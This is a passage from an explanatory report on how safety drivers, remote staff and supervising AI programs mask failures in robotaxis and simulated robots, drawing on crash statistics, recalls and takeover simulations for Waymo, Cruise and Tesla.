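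Even known crashes can be hard to recreate. *TRACE* (2026) rebuilt crashes in CARLA from US government crash reports. Of the 65 scenes for which it could build a map, 52 (80%) produced a collision. If a takeover simulator also found 80% of contacts, the 27 that Waymo found would imply about 34 in total. A simulation based on Waymo's detailed sensor recordings should do better than one based on written reports, but the people rebuilding the *TRACE* scenes had the advantage of knowing that each should end in a crash.

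World models need the same kind of test. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes one that uses 100 source videos and measures collision recall, the share of those videos for which the model generates a video containing a collision. Reviewers who don't know which model made a video also record how each missed collision disappeared. The other road user may change course or vanish, the car may leave its assigned path, or the scene may freeze. These records help engineers find the cause, which matters because a vanished cyclist needs a different fix from an overcautious simulated driver.

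Physical tests can check how a simulated vehicle moves. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares a simulated and a real car performing a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins round to face forwards. The researchers ran the real trials only at about 6 m/s, where the simulation predicted that the car could complete the turn. The real car rotated as predicted, but comparing the two sets of data revealed a defect that neither showed alone. As with robot arms tested at reduced speed, agreement between simulation and reality in the safest conditions is weak evidence that they would agree in dangerous ones.

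### The same scene with and without a supervisor

If a robot can start again from the same position, a team can run the scene once with a supervisor and once without. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Body and Soul* for RoboHarness-Zero, a system in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supervises another program that controls a robot. Astra could reword the robot's instructions or briefly move the robot itself. All the tests were in simulated kitchens, with no physical robot or human supervisor.

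The control program, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, completed 115 of 200 scenes alone. With Astra supervising, it completed 141, including 37 of the 85 it had failed alone, but it failed 11 scenes that it had previously completed.

The paired runs also show how the program did alone in the scenes where Astra intervened:

| Astra's strongest intervention | Scenes | Completed with Astra | Completed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
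| None | 104 | 102 | 92 |
| Reworded the instruction | 31 | 19 | 9 |
| Moved the robot | 65 | 20 | 14 |
| All scenes | 200 | 141 | 115 |

Dropping every run with an intervention gives a success rate of 102/104, or 98%. Counting runs completed with help as successes gives 70.5%, and counting every run with help as a failure gives 51%. When it ran alone, the program actually succeeded 57.5% of the time. Counting help as failure came closest because the program failed alone in 73 of the 96 scenes where Astra intervened.

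The pairing is less reliable for individual scenes. Shen and colleagues also ran a control that repeated the original instruction every eight seconds of simulated time, with no supervising model. It completed 113 scenes, almost as many as the program alone, but it failed in 19 scenes that the program had completed alone and succeeded in 17 where the program had failed.

All 11 successes lost under Astra were also lost in this control, so the losses alone don't show that Astra caused them. Astra probably contributed to three of them, because it missed a grasp and its tool then kept the gripper closed, which prevented another try. Running each scene ten times with and without the supervisor would give a success probability for each condition, instead of a single result that may be luck.

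### Restarting from a saved state

A simulator can return to the moment just before an intervention instead of repeating the whole scene. *RESCUE* saves the state of the simulated robot and its control program, then continues from there many times with small random changes to the movements. In one set of 66 failed runs, only 14 contained a saved moment from which the program had, by a cautious estimate, at least an even chance of succeeding if it simply carried on. The other 52 had none, even early in the run.

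The researchers first checked that restored runs matched the originals. In all 3,000 test replays, the robot's joints moved exactly as before. They then ran a stricter test, in which they switched off the random changes and looked for the known outcome. This revealed a mismatch in the robot's observations in the runs with artificial sensor noise, which they corrected before repeating the affected runs. A restored run therefore has to reproduce the observations the program receives as well as the robot's movements.

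A saved state can also help show whether a crash was avoidable. In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) rewound simulated crashes by one reaction time. They then changed the driving software's settings or swapped in a more cautious program, and let all the vehicles react afresh. The method helps engineers choose which crashes to fix, but it doesn't show what the original software would have done after a takeover.

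In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a test from 2,000 moments when a simulated robot had got into difficulty, for example by losing its grip. They recreated each moment by replaying the robot's actions from the start, and kept it only if the gripper and objects ended up within 2 mm of their original positions and the camera images matched closely. About 97% of the candidates passed. Some difficult moments were very sensitive to small differences in the replay, so this check may have removed some of the cases that are hardest to simulate.

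A program called UnifoLM completed 98.83% of tasks from the normal starting positions but only 48.00% from the difficult moments Li and colleagues selected. They left out moments that were nearly always or almost never recoverable, so 48% isn't a typical recovery rate. Still, the gap shows why an analyst shouldn't assume that a stopped run would have gone as well as an average one.

The simulated outcome also depends on which program controls the robot. In one of the two simulators, programs recovered from their own failures in 15% to 20% of attempts, while the best alternative program recovered in 58% to 70%. This supports Waymo's choice to simulate each takeover with the software that was driving at the time.

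Simulated outcomes also depend on when the simulation starts. In the other simulator, a program called π0.5 completed 64.4% of tasks when it started from the difficult moments and 74.0% when it started 30 steps earlier. A team that starts its simulations slightly too early could therefore conclude that many interventions were unnecessary.

### Why handling objects is harder to simulate

A car's motion before any contact is fairly predictable over a few seconds. If a car brakes at 5 m/s² for two seconds and the simulator gets the braking wrong by 3%, the car's position will be off by 30 cm. This changes the outcome only if the car would have hit or missed something by less than that. Predicting what other people would do is harder.

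When a robot handles objects, an equally small error can change the outcome. Suppose a gripper squeezes a 1.2 kg plate between two fingers with a force of 20 N, and the friction coefficient is 0.30. The fingers can support 2 × 0.30 × 20 = 12.0 N, just more than the plate's weight of 11.8 N. If the coefficient is 0.29, about 3% lower, they can support only 11.6 N, and the plate slips and can break.

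Abduction is also harder, because cameras can't measure friction and the gripper often hides the point of contact. A wet patch on the plate might not be visible. If the operator stops the arm before the plate slips, the rest of the recording may contain no evidence that it was about to slip.

Handling tasks also take longer. The scenes in Shen and colleagues' test lasted 57 seconds on average, while Waymo simulates a few seconds after a takeover. Each contact can change the next step, for example by pushing a cup into the arm's path. If a task has six contacts and the simulator has a 95% chance of getting each one right, it has about a 74% chance of getting all six right.

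Simulated failures may also omit the worst outcomes. All 262 failures in *RESCUE* were timeouts, and the researchers warn that real hardware may add contact forces and damage that their simulations lack. Their results can show whether the robot would have finished the task, but not whether it would have broken something.

Unlike a car company, a laboratory can have the robot arm handle plastic glasses and randomly ignore some of the operator's stops. Simulating what would happen next each time, before letting the arm continue, would test the simulator on the kind of event it needs to predict. The simulation would also have to use plastic glasses, because plastic slides and tips differently from glass, and the test still wouldn't show how often glass ones would break.

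## What driverless robotaxis revealed

Once a robotaxi company removes its safety drivers, it can observe on the road the outcomes it previously had to predict by simulation. But companies often change the software, streets and operating hours at about the same time, so removing the driver isn't necessarily what changed the crash rate.

### One city with and without safety drivers

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* avoids one of these problems by comparing cars in San Francisco, off the freeways. Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi company.

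| Driving | Period | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised cars, four companies | December 2019 to November 2022 | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless | September 2022 to August 2023 | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless | March 2022 to August 2023 | 727,000 | 44 | 60.5 |
| Uber drivers | 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |

Waymo's driverless crash rate is close to the supervised rate, but with only 14 crashes, the true rate could be from about 8 to 24 per million miles. Cruise's driverless crash rate is nearly four times the supervised rate, a gap too large to be due to chance.

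The supervised row pools Waymo, Cruise, Lyft and Zoox, so neither Waymo nor Cruise has a separate "before" figure. The study may also undercount driverless miles, because it takes them from state reports on passenger programmes, while many of the crashes come from a federal database that covers all driverless cars. Cruise had announced its first million driverless miles by April 2023, already more than the study counts up to August. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* put the combined total for Waymo and Cruise at more than 4 million miles in the city since the start of 2023, though some of those miles may have been supervised. If the study missed most of Cruise's miles, the company's true crash rate could have been close to the supervised rate.

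### Waymo's first million driverless miles

Victor, Kusano and colleagues analysed Waymo's first million miles with nobody behind the wheel, in parts of California and Arizona. The cars had 20 contacts and no reported injuries. Nine contacts caused no damage, and two were comparable to crashes in which the police file a report and a vehicle needs towing.

The supervised 2020 data had about 3 actual contacts per million miles, or about 8 with the simulated ones. The driverless rate was about 17 contacts per million miles higher than the first figure and more than double the second. These differences don't show how many contacts safety drivers prevented or the simulations missed, because the supervised miles were all around Phoenix, the driverless miles included California, and the software had changed in between.

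*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* reports that the Waymo car was stationary in 55% of the driverless contacts. A safety driver can rarely prevent such contacts, and they are probably more common on crowded streets. Suppose a car has 8 contacts per million miles in Phoenix and 32 in a denser city, and drives half its miles in each. It will average 20, even if simulations correctly predicted the 8 in Phoenix.

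A fair test of the simulations would compare their prediction for one software version on one set of streets with that version's later driverless results on the same streets.

### Waymo's current crash rates

The best independent comparison with human drivers is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group. It covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and events that weren't real crashes, then kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Across all companies, that left 22% of the 736 public-road crashes in which the automation was on.

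Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes, or 1.3 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample there was small. Injury crashes were 81% less common than for human drivers.

Another 25 of Waymo's crashes happened under supervision. IIHS could not directly compare supervised and driverless crash rates because it had mileage only for the driverless cars. No other company publishes even its driverless mileage.

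Other studies count different outcomes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's own results to the end of June, published in September 2026, imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

| What counts | Driverless miles | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
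|---|---|---|---|
| Any contact | 1 million | 20 | |
| Crashes that people would report to the police | About 50 million | 1.3 | 68% fewer |
| Insurance claims for damaged property | 25.3 million | | 88% fewer |
| Insurance claims for injuries | 25.3 million | | 92% fewer |
| Crashes with any injury | Over 270 million | 0.7 | 82% fewer |

Most of the 15-fold drop in Waymo's crash rate between the first row and the second occurs because the second row leaves out minor contacts.

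Comparisons with human drivers also depend on which drivers are chosen. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a Hunter College analysis which found that Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York City's taxi and ride-hailing drivers. Waymo's own figure for serious crashes is 95% below its human benchmark. Both results can be right, because Waymo compares its cars with drivers in the cities where they operate. Neither benchmark helps much in judging what safety drivers had been preventing, because both compare driverless cars with people rather than with supervised cars.

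### Failures missing from the crash counts

Many of the problems that appeared after the safety drivers left involved no crash. A person behind the wheel would have ended most of them within seconds.

The simplest failure that a safety driver hides is a car that stops and stays stopped. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars blocked intersections as a crowd of more than 100,000 left a fireworks show in San Francisco. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that some drivers were stuck behind them for more than three hours. Several cars ran out of battery, and tow trucks couldn't reach them through the traffic. A safety driver would have driven around the obstruction or pulled over.

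Supervised tests can show that a car tends to hesitate, and Aurora's 2020 example suggests that they have. But in that example the operators took over and ended the delay. If a stopped car does more harm the longer it blocks the road, supervised tests show how often such delays begin but very little about how bad they would get without a takeover.

The same problem is more serious at emergency scenes. On 8 July 2026 the federal regulator, NHTSA, wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. The letter also lists failures to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones, which NHTSA's administrator called "a functional insufficiency", according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles,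 NHTSA Says* (2026).

In 2023, San Francisco's fire department had already recorded more than 60 incidents with Waymo and Cruise cars, including some in which the cars trapped fire engines inside their stations. Understanding AI calculated that this was fewer than one incident per 60,000 miles. As a disengagement rate, that would have been among the best in California, but a fleet driving 15 million miles a month at that rate would still have up to 250 incidents a month.

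Test cars must often have passed fire engines and ambulances, so supervised tests could have revealed the problem. But a careful safety driver would probably take over on the approach, before the car could drive over a hose, and the log would then contain an ordinary precautionary takeover. There is no public evidence that supervised tests showed how the cars would behave inside an emergency scene.

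Flooded roads are harder to test. Waymo recalled its software in 2026 after its cars drove onto them. Supervised testing could have exposed this fault only if the operators kept the automation on in heavy rain and let the car get close to the water. In the 2020 data, Waymo's driverless cars did not operate in heavy rain. There is no public evidence that supervised tests exposed the fault before the driverless cars did.

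Supervised testing hardly reveals mass stoppages. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, nearly 1,600 Waymo cars froze for at least two minutes. If safety drivers had been in the cars when they met the dark traffic lights, they would have taken over and continued, and testers would have seen many separate takeovers instead of a mass stoppage.

Stopped cars may also need help from the same remote staff. If 1,600 cars need help at once, 50 people are available, and each answer takes one minute, the last cars wait 32 minutes for an answer. A test with 20 cars and the same staff would never produce a queue, because there would always be more staff than cars.

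Supervised tests could more easily have included a freeway construction zone. In May 2026 a Waymo car carrying two passengers entered a closed lane near San Francisco, swerved through the cones and accelerated to highway speed past workers. A safety driver would surely have stopped it at the first cones. Weeks later, Waymo recalled the software and took its cars off freeways while it worked on a fix. It is not publicly known whether safety drivers had already taken over at such places during supervised tests.

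Federal crash statistics leave out most of these events. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) gives the example of a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Such an event doesn't affect the crash rate unless somebody hits something. California's new reports on immobilised vehicles should capture some of these events.

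### The school-bus recall

US drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted what other road users would do. This sometimes caused the software to classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car moved off.

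Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. In the first event it knows of, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus with its stop arm out. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. When it reported the recall in December, it knew of 12 related citations but no collisions.

A supervised test could have shown this fault, but ordinary test driving might easily have missed it. By late November, schools had documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo's driverless fleet was covering about 15 million miles a month, so there was roughly one documented violation per 1.4 million miles. At that rate, 100,000 supervised miles with the new release would have had about a 7% chance of including one. The true rate was probably higher, because many violations happen off camera. A staged test with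 a parked bus would have been much more efficient, if it reproduced whatever caused the software to treat the car as being in the way.

There is no public evidence that a supervised test caught the fault. Waymo says it identified the first known event through field monitoring. Even if a safety driver had braked as the car began to move, the takeover might have looked unnecessary. A simulation that checked only for contact would probably have found none, since none of the actual violations led to a collision.

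The case also weakens the argument that past miles show the current software is safe. Before this release, Waymo had driven more than 100 million driverless miles, but on other software. Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a frequent critic of Waymo, makes this point in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* and predicts that existing abilities can fail again after major changes. He also argues that the company's explanation does not fit the videos, many of which show cars that never visibly slowed down.

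Later events support some of this doubt. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. Some of these later incidents may have had other causes, and in at least one, a person in a remote office gave the car a wrong answer.

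### Cruise's disengagements and its driverless failures

Cruise's record looked very good while its cars had safety drivers. In the California data that Hong and colleagues analysed, its rate had fallen to about one disengagement every 20,000 miles by late 2019, about the same as Waymo's.

Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (Guzman, 2023) says the city received 92 reports of incidents with Cruise cars in the second half of that year. One car ran over a fire hose that firefighters were using. In January 2023, firefighters broke another Cruise car's front window to keep it from doing the same. Cruise said its cars sometimes entered a "fail state" and paused for long periods because they were designed to stop when they could not confidently determine the safest path.

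That design works well with a safety driver, who can take over and drive on. The takeover might not have counted as a disengagement under California's old rule, so cars could often get stuck and still have a low disengagement rate.

The incidents also show that cars in a fleet can repeat the same mistake. A cyclist in Austin saw a Cruise car drift into a bicycle lane, waited to see whether others would do the same, and saw two more do it within minutes. Ten such errors on one street are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, with or without a safety driver.

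Cruise's worst failure came on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November, Cruise recalled the software because it could pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still.

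A safety driver might not have prevented the first impact, but would almost certainly have kept the car still afterwards. Safety drivers normally take control after a collision, so supervised miles give almost no evidence about what the software would do next. A staged test with a dummy under the car could have revealed this fault, but disengagement counts could not. Simulations like those Waymo used in 2020 would not have shown the dragging either, because they estimated severity from the first impact alone.

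### Tesla with and without monitors

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front seat of each car. By mid-January 2026, the cars had been in 14 crashes (Gioino, 2026, *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*). Some were very minor, such as backing into an object at 1 mph, but in one, a car hit a fixed object at 17 mph. Tesla withheld its descriptions of the crashes as confidential business information, so outsiders could not tell what the monitors had done.

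Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. The latest federal crash data, which run to September, appear in Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a blog by an analyst critical of the company. They include 19 crashes with monitors and 24 without. The crash counts come from reports that Tesla had to file, while the mileage is less certain:

| Operation | Crashes | Miles | Basis for the miles | Crashes per million miles |
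|---|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, to mid-January 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | Estimate, based on 700,000 paid miles through November | 17.5 |
| Driverless, to September 2026 | 24 | Nearly 2 million | Total given by Motorhead | About 12 |

Removing the monitors did not necessarily make the cars safer. Chance could explain the difference in crash rates, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 10 to 29 crashes per million miles with monitors and 8 to 18 without. The rate with monitors is also too high if the paid miles leave out driving without passengers. By the summer, Tesla had expanded to other cities and had presumably changed its software, either of which could also have affected the crash rate.

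Tesla has also not published how often its monitors intervened, so nobody outside the company can apply the formula C + qD. If they intervened once per thousand miles and 1% of those interventions prevented a crash, they would have prevented 8 crashes in 800,000 miles. The corrected rate would then be 27.5 crashes per million miles instead of 17.5. If they intervened ten times as often and still prevented a crash 1% of the time, the rate would be 117.5.

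The driverless crashes rose from about three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles. With numbers this small, two months of higher counts are weak evidence of a trend, particularly if the fleet was growing quickly.

On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. These cars have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Without temporary controls, a monitor on board could not steer around a hazard, so supervised testing of a Cybercab would differ from Tesla's testing of its earlier robotaxis. NHTSA has opened an inquiry into how Tesla certified that the car meets federal safety standards.

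### Remote staff who still intervene

Driverless cars still get human help. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice while the software keeps driving. In remote driving, that person steers and brakes. Both can interrupt a failure, so driverless results also reflect the combined performance of the car and the people helping it.

Remote assistance is usually too slow to prevent a collision that is a second away. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, after braking from 17 mph. The child reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the remote assistant then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The assistant did not hide the crash or make it less severe, but may have kept the car from blocking the road for longer.

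Remote assistants can still hide slower failures. If a car stops in front of a flooded road and an assistant sends it another way, nobody learns whether it would have driven into the water. Driverless crash rates are still much better evidence about the software than supervised crash rates are, but counts of stuck or lost cars depend on how many assistants are available and how quickly they answer. The passengers in the construction zone, for example, pressed a button for help, and nobody answered until the car had left the freeway.

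Companies reveal little about the work of their remote staff. Senator Edward Markey questioned them and found that they differed in where these staff worked, what qualifications they had and how much delay the connection could have (Markey, 2026). He called the industry "deeply opaque" about its reliance on human operators and asked NHTSA in March 2026 to investigate. A useful public record would include requests for help per thousand miles, waiting times, and what the car did after each answer.

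### Failures caused by the people who step in

Human help can also cause failures. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The software might have waited if nobody had answered.

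Motorhead counts five Tesla crashes in which a remote driver was controlling the car, three of them after Tesla began removing its monitors. If those three are among the 24 driverless crashes, a person was driving in one out of eight. In one of the remote-driving crashes, according to Walford, the remote driver took a car that had stopped at a dead end in Houston onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla reported that its automation was engaged in all five crashes. In four, the car had stopped or could not continue before the remote driver took over, so the software's failure led to the takeover even though a person caused the crash. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 contain no case of remote driving.

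Safety drivers may also cause crashes, which would make the software look worse than it is in supervised records. In San Francisco, 26 of the 145 supervised crashes came just after a disengagement. If none of those 26 would have happened without a takeover, excluding them would lower the supervised rate from 15.7 to 12.9 crashes per million miles.

This is an extreme assumption. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* attributes these crashes to the automation. It also cites an analysis of crash sequences in which Song and colleagues concluded that 68% of disengagements came when a collision was otherwise imminent. That is far above Waymo's share of less than one in a thousand, probably because they started from crashes rather than from all disengagements.

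Waymo's 2020 data suggest that takeovers prevent many more contacts than they cause. Only two contacts followed a takeover, while simulations indicated that takeovers prevented 27. Insurance data may also support this. According to a reader's comment on the Understanding AI article, cars with safety drivers did better than driverless ones in an early study of claims against Waymo, particularly for minor damage. The two groups may have driven on different streets with different software, so safety drivers may not explain all of the difference.
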